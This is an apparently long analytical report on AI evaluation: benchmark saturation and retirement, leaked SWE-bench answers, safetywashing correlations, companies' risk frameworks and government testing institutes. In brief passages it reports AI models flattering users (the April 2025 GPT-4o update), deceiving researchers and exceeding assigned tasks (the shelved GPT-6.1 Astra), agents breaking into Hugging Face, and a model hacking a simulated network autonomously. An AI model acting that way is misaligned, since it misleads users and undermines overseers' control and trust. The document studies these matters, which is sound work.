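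In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the next model scored 62.7% with the standard harness, in a run that cost $26,000. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the same model scored 99.9% with OpenAI's harness. The second title overstates the harness's role if that harness worked like OpenAI's July settings, which gave the model no information about the games and only let it remember its own work. A customer using OpenAI's software would get performance closer to the higher score. But comparing different companies' models requires a common setup, and on the standard harness Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. ARC Prize's choice of harness therefore affects both which company appears to lead and whether models still have room to improve on the test.

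FrontierMath's hardest tier lasted slightly longer. The best model solved about 5% of it in July 2025, and GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 31% by early 2026. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

Benchmarks such as MNIST and ImageNet guided research for years. El Filali and Bedar (2026) write in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that benchmarks now wear out in months. GPQA lasted longer. Greg Burnham pointed out on Epoch AI's podcast that it appeared at the end of 2023 and was only really saturated about two years later, even though a new generation of reasoning models came out in between. GPQA's makers had paid several experts to review each question and had tested the questions on experts from other fields to make sure they were hard.

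Burnham also argued that a saturated test is still informative. A test that models pass on the day it comes out shows that the models can do something its makers had thought they couldn't. But it can't show which model is best or how fast models are improving, so developers and researchers will look for another test.

### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, citing faulty tasks and leaked answers. At least six engineers had checked each of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. In 35.5% of these problems, the unit tests required a detail that the task never mentioned. One set of tests required a function named "get_annotation", so a working fix that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out. One description covered a single fault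 in a mathematics program, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three.

The audit found serious flaws in about 82 of the 138 problems. The full benchmark has 500 problems, so if those 82 can't be solved without inside knowledge, the highest honest score is about 84%. The best published score was 80.9%, so the benchmark was probably close to saturated, even though models seemed stuck about 19 points below full marks.

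Models could apparently exceed that ceiling by using memorized information. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, or 6.2% of the benchmark. That is about as much as the best score had risen in the previous six months. One of these tasks required a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning included the software version that had introduced it.

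To find out how far the leaks had spread, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each task. GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them, so OpenAI used another model to check for that. OpenAI also said that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen in training, but it didn't publish the size of this effect. The leaks had reached all three developers, but we don't know whose score they raised most.

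OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a stopgap because the same questioning had found fewer leaks there, and no model could recite a complete fix. OpenAI apparently paid less attention to whether the new tasks worked, and it later had to withdraw the recommendation.

Nobody else had to go along with this. Epoch AI still lists the benchmark on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, with the label "Flawed", and runs 484 of its tasks. Most tests go out of use when enough developers stop quoting them, usually without an announcement, a list of faults or advice about what to do with the old scores.

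### Rules for retiring a test

San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025), in *Deprecating Benchmarks*, propose a more orderly process. They give seven reasons to retire a benchmark:

- The best models have saturated it.
- Its questions or answers have leaked into training data.
- Some answers are so common that a model can do well by always choosing them.
- Too many of its answers are wrong.
- The task no longer matters, or models have effectively solved it.
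- It depends on a simplification that no longer holds.
- The meaning of its words or labels has changed.

A benchmark can also be partly retired. One review found errors in 57% of the MMLU virology questions it analysed, but estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions had errors. It would make sense to drop or repair the virology section and keep the rest. San Joaquin and colleagues set no thresholds, and want decisions to build up through precedent, as in case law.

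A test's creators would normally be the ones to retire it. They would first assess its faults, then publish a report with the reasons, a timetable, a replacement and guidance on old results, and finally notify its users. If the creators had run out of money or refused, a government agency, an industry body or a public-interest group could retire the test instead, and the creators could appeal. In the EU, the European AI Office could keep a list of retired tests for dangerous abilities, and companies would have to update their documents when a test they had used was added to the list.

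San Joaquin and colleagues believe that outsiders need this power because companies have little incentive to give up tests that make their models look good. OpenAI's decision is only weak evidence against this view, because a company loses little by dropping a test on which all the leading models have nearly the same score.

Speed is a bigger problem for the proposal. Its hypothetical retirement report for the original SWE-bench gives users six months' notice and recommends SWE-bench Verified as the replacement. OpenAI abandoned that replacement seven months after the paper came out. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro reached 80% in eight months, so a six-month notice period would have taken up most of the benchmark's useful life. The proposal allows immediate notices for critical faults, but regulators would probably have to use them often.

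San Joaquin and colleagues suggest that blocking access to models whose developers tested them on retired benchmarks could speed up the change. This seems too strict, because an old score does no harm beside a new one. As El Filali and Bedar explain, engineers also run old benchmarks to check that a new version of a model hasn't got worse, and a saturated benchmark works well for that. Requiring developers to label results from retired benchmarks would be enough.

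### Who can produce the next test

When tests last only months, people who can write new ones quickly have more influence over what everybody measures. The host of Epoch's podcast put the cost of benchmarks like FrontierMath in the millions of dollars. Burnham thought the sum should be compared with AI companies' revenue, which would make it look small, but a university department can't afford it. Tom Adamczewski, MirrorCode's developer, said that if all other tests were saturated, it would be very valuable to be the one team with a test that wasn't. That team would also decide what the whole field talked about for the next few months.

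Money doesn't remove the shortage of experts. Many mathematicians can contribute to FrontierMath: Open Problems, but Burnham reviews every problem himself, which he called a limiting factor. His judgement about which problems are interesting enough therefore affects which mathematics AI companies attempt. Adamczewski was the main experienced engineer on MirrorCode and thought the work would have gone much faster with three such engineers. He guessed that AI tools doubled his speed, though he was very unsure of the figure.

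Early access to models may be the hardest advantage for outsiders to match. El Filali and Bedar advise that frontier models should score between 0.1% and 10% on a new test, and say that a test on which the best model already scores 80% is "already dead". To hit that range, the test's makers have to predict what models will be able to do when the test comes out, perhaps many months after work on it begins. Adamczewski, for example, expected MirrorCode to be very hard and misjudged what models could do. A developer, by contrast, can try its questions on an unreleased model and discard the ones the model already answers.

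Fast turnover also leaves less time for criticism. FutureHouse published its review of Humanity's Last Exam six months after the exam came out, while the best models were still far from a perfect score. By the time OpenAI reported the broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, developers had been comparing models on it for months and the test was nearly worn out. Critics can still correct the record, but they are less likely to change which test people use.

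Outsiders with a good idea but little money can still choose what a test measures, though they may struggle to produce a replacement once models pass it. Burnham suggested releasing a small trial version first and expanding it only if models fail. He said that anyone who spends half a day failing to get a model to do a useful task has found a possible benchmark. ARC Prize is a non-profit, yet OpenAI cared enough about ARC-AGI-3 to dispute its settings in public.

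### Humanity's First Exam

On 24 November 2026, Google released a successor that tests how dependably models do easy things. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) argues that benchmark makers have neglected this and concentrated on the hardest thing a model can do. The exam asks models, for example, to count the mugs without steam in a picture or to name the colours of certain letters in a neon sign. It has 544 questions in 136 families, each made up of an original question and three close variants.

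Suppose a model has a 97% chance of answering any question correctly, and its errors are independent. The chance that it gets at least one of four answers right is practically 100%, but the chance that it gets all four right is

$$0.97^4 \approx 0.885$$

Another model might also average 97% because it always fails the same 3% of questions. It would get all four tries right on the other 97%. An ordinary accuracy score can't distinguish these two models, although a business could work around the second one's mistakes much more easily.

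Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models, and the five best answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Those five averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants in a family. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4%, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. Questions about images accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and more reasoning time helped much less with these than with text.

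The exam's makers looked for failures, so these figures don't show how often models fail at easy tasks in general. They kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. They also wanted failures that would look absurd to the public, and collected their first examples from social media. An equally easy but dull task, such as copying an invoice number, would have been less likely to get in.

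The choice of those five models could also have affected the ranking. Two came from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, so a question that only a Google or Anthropic model got wrong had more chances of being included. If newer models share their predecessors' weaknesses, this would give OpenAI a small advantage. Kelly and colleagues don't appear to have built the exam to favour their own employer, since a rival's model came first.

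The new scoring rule makes the exam better at separating the leading models. If we apply Akhtar and colleagues' index to the single-try scores of 98% and 96%, $S$ is about 0.85, so the exam would have been highly saturated at release. For the consistency scores of 92.4% and 80.5% over 136 families, $S$ is about 0.48, which is only moderate. But the best model failed in only about ten families. The five models used to choose the questions were also the ones available in May and June, and better ones had come out by November. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that Google has kept about 80% of the questions private and is offering $50,000 in a three-week public contest for tasks that still defeat frontier models. The contest lets outsiders suggest what the next version should measure, but Google will decide what goes into it.

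## Which safety questions get measured

Developers change their capability tests as models improve, but they base many of their most important safety tests on a list of risks. Leading developers publish these lists in risk frameworks, which name categories of danger, such as biological weapons, and set a capability threshold for each. Staff then write or borrow tests to find out whether a model has crossed a threshold, and the company promises extra safeguards if it has. The company may also test for harms outside these categories, but it hasn't committed to doing so.

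### How a category leads to tests

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI tracks a capability only if its danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Requiring that a risk be measurable makes sense because a company can't enforce a threshold without a test, but it favours risks that already have tests. A danger that nobody can measure yet is less likely to attract funding to develop a test. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* partly addresses this by adding research categories for emerging capabilities.

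GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model at this level, given suitable tools and access, can break into many well-defended systems through previously unknown flaws without step-by-step human direction. OpenAI decided on 7 August 2026 that Astra might qualify, and began monitoring every use of the model with tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that this monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. After more tests, OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September.

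A threshold can still leave a company a lot of freedom. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the second version, criticizes the framework for hardly mentioning the tests themselves, which readers have to look for in system cards. At the time, OpenAI also hadn't decided what it would do about a model at the Critical level. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

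Here is how three developers' categories compare, using the 2024 policy for Anthropic:

| Risk | OpenAI (April 2025) | Anthropic (October 2024) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Threshold | Threshold |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research category | Threshold | Threshold |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | Under study | Threshold |
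| Automated AI research | Tracked | Threshold | Threshold |
| Persuasion or manipulation | Dropped | Not included | Added |

The companies disagree most clearly about persuasion. OpenAI had tracked it since 2023 but removed it from its list of tracked risks in April 2025, and five months later Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own. The companies had judged differently which risks were severe and measurable enough to track, without evidence that the danger to their users had changed in opposite directions.

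Two of the frameworks have changed since those versions. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1, merges the categories of AI research and misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions). *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, considers it an improvement but says the company still relies on its own judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders. Anthropic's policy originally committed it to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. The version that took effect in July, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), devotes much of its text to risk reports and how outsiders should review them. Anthropic still reports on the risk of automated AI research, and METR reviewed that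 part of its assessment of the July models.

### Who proposed the categories

Most of the categories appeared in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, a May 2023 paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, universities and non-profits. It listed nine dangerous capabilities, including cyberattacks, acquiring weapons, persuasion and helping to develop AI. Anthropic published the first company policy that September. AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy* summarises its higher-risk capabilities as help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and autonomous research. OpenAI followed in December. Google DeepMind's policy, the third, came in May 2024 and covers autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*.

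Other companies then adopted similar policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares 12 of them. Most set capability thresholds, nine specify how often the company will test, and eight describe conditions for halting development.

GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, says these frameworks also served as a basis for laws in California, New York and the EU. OpenAI now has a separate document for legal compliance, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which overlaps with the Preparedness Framework but may define catastrophic risk differently. A list that a fairly small group of researchers drew up in 2023 therefore influenced what companies test and what governments ask them to report. The list's cyber category, at least, has turned out to be a good choice.

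### When a safety score mostly measures capability

A widely used safety test can also measure the wrong thing. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether popular safety benchmarks measured anything beyond a model's general capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, such as MMLU and GSM8K, and put them on the same scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted mix of the 12 scores that varied most between models. This mix explained 70.8% of the variation in the scores, and they used each model's weighted total as its capability score.

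Next they ranked the models twice, by capability and by a safety benchmark, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. With $n$ models and no ties, if $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks, the Spearman correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for capability and 1, 3, 2, 4, 5 for safety. The squared differences add up to 2, so the correlation is $1 - 12/120 = 0.9$, or 90%. If the safety ranks were 4, 5, 3, 1, 2, the squared differences would add up to 36 and the correlation would be −80%.

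These are some of the results, with every benchmark scored so that higher means safer:

| Benchmark | What it is meant to test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Supervising models on long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Moral judgement | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Matching human preferences | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment in decisions | 33.2% |
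| Human Jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests despite tricks | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

Capability rises with more computing power and training data, so a developer could expect its next, larger model to score higher on ETHICS without doing any safety work. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting such a gain as progress in safety. By their count, around half of the benchmarks they studied were open to this. For example, Google DeepMind used part of the bias test BBQ as a safety measure, though that part correlates with capability at 76.8%. BBQ's makers had included it only as a comparison for the part that tests bias.

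As a reference point for what counts as high, Ren and colleagues note that capability benchmarks correlate with one another at 67.5% on average. A better comparison is a typical capability benchmark's correlation with the capability score itself. That score explains 70.8% of the variation, so the correlation is roughly $\sqrt{0.708}$, or 84%. ETHICS and TruthfulQA come close to this, so they rank models much as an ordinary capability test would. Chatbot Arena's correlation is noticeably lower, at 62.1%, although Ren and colleagues treat it as highly correlated too.

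Small choices in scoring can decide which group a benchmark belongs to. Calibration means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Imagine one model that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time, and another that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated. But the Brier score, a common measure that averages the squared gap between confidence and outcome, gives them different results (lower is better):

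$$0.9 \times 0.1^2 + 0.1 \times 0.9^2 = 0.09 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.6 \times 0.4^2 + 0.4 \times 0.6^2 = 0.24$$

Of two perfectly calibrated models, the more accurate one can get a better Brier score. In language models, Brier scores correlated with accuracy at 95.5%, while a measure of calibration error alone, which would give both of those models a perfect zero, correlated at only 20.1%.

### Does it matter if safety improves with capability?

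Some safety properties improve as models become more capable. A model that knows more medicine will probably make fewer dangerous mistakes, and its users have no reason to care whether a safety team caused the improvement. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that capability can lift some properties "like a rising tide", but argue that overall risk may still grow because the same models also know more about weapons. They want safety researchers to skip problems that larger models will solve anyway. That is reasonable advice about where to spend research money, but a hospital choosing a model still needs to know how often it misleads patients. A safety test can therefore be useful to buyers even if its scores correlate with capability.

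The correlations can't show what caused the higher scores. Companies that could afford the largest models may also have done the most safety training, in which case their models would score higher on both kinds of benchmark even if capability had no effect on safety. Ren and colleagues' results for base models partly address this, because those models have had only pretraining. TruthfulQA correlated with capability at 69.7% and MT-Bench at 64.2%, lower than for chat models but still high.

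The treatment of WMDP is less convincing. Ren and colleagues consider it safe from safetywashing because scores fall as models become more capable. But the correlation of −87.5% is nearly as strong as QuALITY's, so a WMDP score also mostly reflects how capable a model is, and a weak model can earn a good one. The benchmark is better for checking whether a particular method has removed dangerous knowledge from a particular model. Most of the researchers, including Dan Hendrycks, worked at the Center for AI Safety, which helped create WMDP. However, they also criticize ETHICS, another benchmark Hendrycks had worked on as lead.

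### Later checks on newer models

No one appears to have repeated the whole study on current models, but others have tested parts of it. *Safety, or Just Capability* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four safety benchmarks for AI agents. In one of these, R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. R-Judge's main score correlated with MMLU at 0.76, but the share of harmless records that a model correctly labeled safe correlated at only 0.16. Whether the benchmark tracked capability therefore again depended on the scoring rule.

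That main score, called F1, combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its warnings that are right. About 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that labelled every record unsafe would catch all of them and be right 52.7% of the time, which gives

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.527 \times 1}{0.527 + 1} \approx 0.69$$

Five of the 21 models scored lower than this, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

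AgentHarm, another of the four, has almost the reverse problem of safetywashing, because a model can appear safe when it is only incapable. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, and the score doesn't separately record whether the agent refused. Of the 18 models with results on all three of the widely run tests, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, scored as the safest on AgentHarm. It may have refused the tasks, or it may have been unable to do them. The same model judged only 4% of the harmless records in R-Judge to be safe, the worst result of the 18.

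The study also shows that correlations from small samples can be unreliable. With seven models, Wang, Han and colleagues found an apparent trade-off between clearing harmless records and doing well on AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. The original *Safetywashing* study had 26 chat models, so its strongest correlations are unlikely to be flukes, but the weaker ones could easily change with a different set of models.

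*PropensityBench* (2025) tests whether models choose harmful tools when they have the option. It found only a weak relationship between models' scores on this test and their Arena ratings. Models were more inclined to choose harmful tools in cybersecurity and self-proliferation than in other areas. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused data from *Safetywashing* for nine benchmarks that had been fairly distinct from capability. Apart from three jailbreak tests, many of these benchmarks correlated very little with one another. A model that does well on bias may therefore do badly on sycophancy, and an overall "safety score" would hide this.

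### Bias, privacy, labour and the environment

Many effects of AI on society fall outside the severe-risk categories. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined how developers and outsiders report on seven of them, including bias, environmental costs, privacy and the working conditions of people who label data. They read 186 reports that developers published with new models and 248 sources that appeared after release, most by outsiders. They scored each subject from 0 (no evaluation) to 3 (an evaluation described in enough detail to understand properly). They also interviewed ten people who worked for developers.

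Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64. (The quarterly figures for release reports work out at about 0.56, so the 0.77 probably includes what developers published later.) The gap is partly due to the researchers searching for outside studies by subject. A paper on bias would come up because it had evaluated bias, while a developer's report got a zero for every subject it left out. It is fairer to conclude that outsiders describe their evaluations in detail and that developers often don't report any.

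Outsiders can also test a model for bias or offensive content without the developer's help, but they can't see the developer's electricity bills or its contracts with data workers. Only 15 of the 186 release reports mentioned data and moderation labour, and outsiders had published almost nothing about it.

Averaging the quarterly figures by the number of models released gives a rough picture of the trend in developers' reports:

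| Subject | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | January to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Sensitive content | 1.12 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Environmental costs | 1.71 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.23 |
| Privacy | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Data and moderation labour | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

The mix of developers changed over these years, and the 2022 averages cover only 17 models. But Reuel and colleagues found declines within companies too. Meta, for instance, reported on bias in detail for its early Llama models and only vaguely for its most recent release. Developers paid the most attention to sensitive content, such as hate speech, and interviewees linked this to companies' fear for their reputations. One said of bias that "it's not a priority right now" and mentioned the political climate. Another said companies avoid reporting their environmental impact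 because they don't want to look bad. A developer with a low score may therefore have run tests and kept the results to itself.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that such behaviour can raise concerns about mental health and emotional dependence.

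The update had passed OpenAI's usual checks. Its scores looked good, and users in a limited trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and went ahead. OpenAI had also started using ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training. People often prefer agreeable answers, so this probably made the model more sycophantic. Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's explanation to a good report on a computer outage and thought it much better than the company's first statement.

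OpenAI could have tested for sycophancy before the launch. Nine months earlier, Ren and colleagues had used a published sycophancy benchmark and found that chat models did worse on it as they became more capable. The benchmark mainly checks whether a model repeats a user's stated opinion, so it might have missed the flattery, but it would have been a starting point. OpenAI's own researchers were also already studying emotional reliance, but their work wasn't part of the decision to launch.

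OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its framework ten days before the GPT-4o update. This probably made no difference, because that category was about changing people's minds, while the model mostly agreed with what they already thought. Sycophancy would have been hard to fit into any of the severe-risk categories, old or new, because each conversation did little damage and the harm came from the number of users.

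### The release OpenAI shelved

In September 2026 a safety test did stop a release. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October as an improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. On 28 September it confirmed that it wouldn't, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The Wall Street Journal had reported that in internal tests the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

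These tests measured the model's behaviour, whereas the Tracked Categories cover capabilities. OpenAI had begun to demand more evidence of good behaviour only that summer. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it paused one kind of training for two weeks, and in August it wrote that it needed an approach extending beyond the current framework. On the day it confirmed the shelving, it also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described alignment tests for models that only OpenAI staff use.

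This is good evidence that a measured safety property can affect a product, but the decision may not have been very expensive. GPT-6 Astra had been out for less than a month, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Customers don't want an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold the model back. It had just advertised GPT-6 Astra's good results on similar tests, and a worse successor would have been awkward to explain. A harder case would be a popular, profitable model that failed a test for a harm its buyers would never notice.

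### Severe future risks or present harms?

People who study AI's harms have long disagreed about which ones to address first. In March 2023, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other researchers replied that the letter was about hypothetical risks and ignored harms already happening, such as the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power in a few companies.

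The main argument for putting severe risks first is that society may not be able to learn from its mistakes. An epidemic can't be reversed the way OpenAI reversed a GPT-4o update after three days. Tests for such risks therefore have to come before the harm, when there is least evidence that it will happen. Ren and colleagues add that research should concentrate on problems that will remain or get worse as models improve, which would exclude some present failings.

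One argument for measuring present harms is that they affect people now, and researchers can check their measurements against what happens to those people. Tests for future catastrophes mostly lack that check. Reuel and colleagues argue that evaluations that leave out social impacts underestimate the risks of deploying a model and make it harder for regulators and the public to decide whether to use it. The people most affected, such as data workers, also have little influence over what a company tests.

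The argument from irreversibility justifies extra effort on severe risks, but not neglecting the rest. Recording the energy used in a training run, for example, doesn't require the biology or hacking expertise that testing for severe risks can. At least one future risk has also become a present one. Automated cyberattacks were on the 2023 list of extreme risks, and OpenAI's agents carried one out three years later. Sycophancy could count as either a present or a future risk, since it harms users now and is also a small example of a model pursuing approval at the expense of the truth.

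### Has one kind of testing crowded out the other?

There doesn't appear to be a simple trade-off between testing for severe risks and work on social impacts. Reuel and colleagues' main comparison lists average scores for how well 16 developers report on social impacts. Five of them (Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta and OpenAI) also appear in METR's list of companies with severe-risk policies. Their overall scores average 0.95, against 0.53 for the other 11. Larger companies probably do more of both, so this doesn't show that one kind of testing helps the other.

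The timing gives mixed evidence on whether severe-risk work crowded out other reporting. Reporting on environmental costs had already fallen by more than half in early 2023, months before the first framework. Competition after ChatGPT's launch in late 2022 fits that timing better. Reporting on bias fell most in the second half of 2024, when Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had frameworks, so crowding out is possible in that case. But none of the interviewees quoted in the study blamed severe-risk work. They talked about politics, reputation, the difficulty of measuring bias and a shortage of staff.

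The evidence about public concern is more direct. In survey experiments that Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published in 2025, people who read about existential risks from AI became more worried about those risks, but no less worried about immediate harms. A company's safety budget may work differently, because an engineer who spends a month testing for cyberattacks can't spend the same month testing for bias.

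Companies' work on severe risks has grown since early 2023, when none of them had yet published a framework, but they now publish less about bias and environmental costs. This is most likely because developers report less when a result could embarrass them and no one requires them to report it. One interviewee said that evaluations often run only if they help sell the product, affect business measures "or if regulation forces us". To find out whether severe-risk testing added to this decline, researchers would need to know how many people and how much computing power each developer assigned to both kinds of work, and what those people had been doing before.

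## What governments choose to test

In the 1980s, DARPA had leverage over speech researchers because it funded their work. Governments have less leverage over frontier developers, but they can still influence measurement by testing models themselves, writing tests into law or paying others to run them.

### Britain's institute and its simulated company

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 from a taskforce set up earlier that year with £100 million. The institute is a research organisation inside the science ministry, not a regulator, and it gets unreleased models through voluntary agreements. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons and cyberattacks, not on bias or freedom of speech.

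The new name changed the institute's work on frontier models less than one might expect, because it was already testing their abilities in biology, hacking and autonomous work in 2024. But a public body was officially leaving bias to others while developers were reporting less about it.

The AI Security Institute built its hardest hacking test itself. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the test, Zero Energy, as a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help, and its quickest run took a little over five hours. Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that the institute had expected the test to last "for a lot longer".

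A model with a 78% chance of success on each run would succeed 12 times in a row only about once in 20 tries, because $0.78^{12} \approx 0.05$. Astra can therefore probably beat this network reliably. But every run attacked the same network, so the result is much weaker evidence about other companies' systems. The simulation had no security staff, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute also tested Astra with its cyber safeguards off, so the result doesn't show what a member of the public could do with it. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still took the result seriously enough to tell organisations to reassess their resilience.

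OpenAI had already given its model the highest cyber rating, but readers mostly had to trust the company's own tests. The institute, a public body with no commercial stake, chose the target and reached a similar conclusion. But OpenAI still had some control. Outsiders can't normally switch off a closed model's safeguards, so the institute almost certainly needed the company's cooperation.

### An American center with three names

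The US Commerce Department created an AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at President Biden's direction, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. The institute is part of NIST, and its first agreements were with Anthropic and OpenAI (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence after President Trump ordered the executive branch in September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as the Commerce Department explains.

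At the time of the first change, FedScoop wrote that the center's main role looked largely unchanged. In *The Law of Evaluation*, a Stanford law article, Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) conclude that the center's focus narrowed towards the abilities of rival countries' models. Both descriptions fit part of its work. The center kept testing American models for dangerous abilities, but a broader kind of evaluation seems to have stalled.

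That broader work was a NIST programme called ARIA, which tested AI applications in realistic use. In its pilot, 51 people tried to make seven applications fail, 19 others used them more naturally, and experts reviewed the results. For one application, the ordinary testers rated the risk of invalid output 5.00 out of 10, while the experts rated it 3.58. For another, the experts saw more risk than the people trying to break it. Each group therefore noticed problems that the other missed. NIST published the pilot in November 2025, but Ho and colleagues found no public evidence of the planned follow-up. One of the center's teams may have taken over some of the work.

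The center has a small budget by the standards of the industry it examines. For 2026, Congress allowed it up to $10 million of the $55 million set aside for NIST's AI research, according to Federal Budget IQ. METR alone wanted about $15 million that year. NIST's budget slides show a request to raise the center's funding from $11 million to $28 million in 2027. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that even British levels of funding might not give the center enough authority, because no law sets out its duties.

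The center's access to models has nevertheless grown. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (Axios, 2026) called this a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. The center also renegotiated its older agreements to match the administration's priorities, according to OrangeSlices AI, and had completed more than 40 evaluations.

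NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and hidden flaws in rival countries' systems among its testing priorities. The center must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad and help secure American dominance of international standards. It has no product to sell, but these duties mean it isn't neutral between American companies and their foreign competitors.

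The center's publications may reflect this. The model assessments NIST featured on its site in late 2026 covered two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. There is also a practical reason, since anyone can download these models and publish the results without negotiating with the developer. The public learns more from the center about Chinese models than about the unreleased American ones it has tested.

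### Secret tests of hacking ability

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order that created a separate testing process. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called it the administration's first direct engagement with evaluating frontier models before release. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, had 60 days to develop classified tests of hacking ability. They also had to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, according to Alston & Bird.

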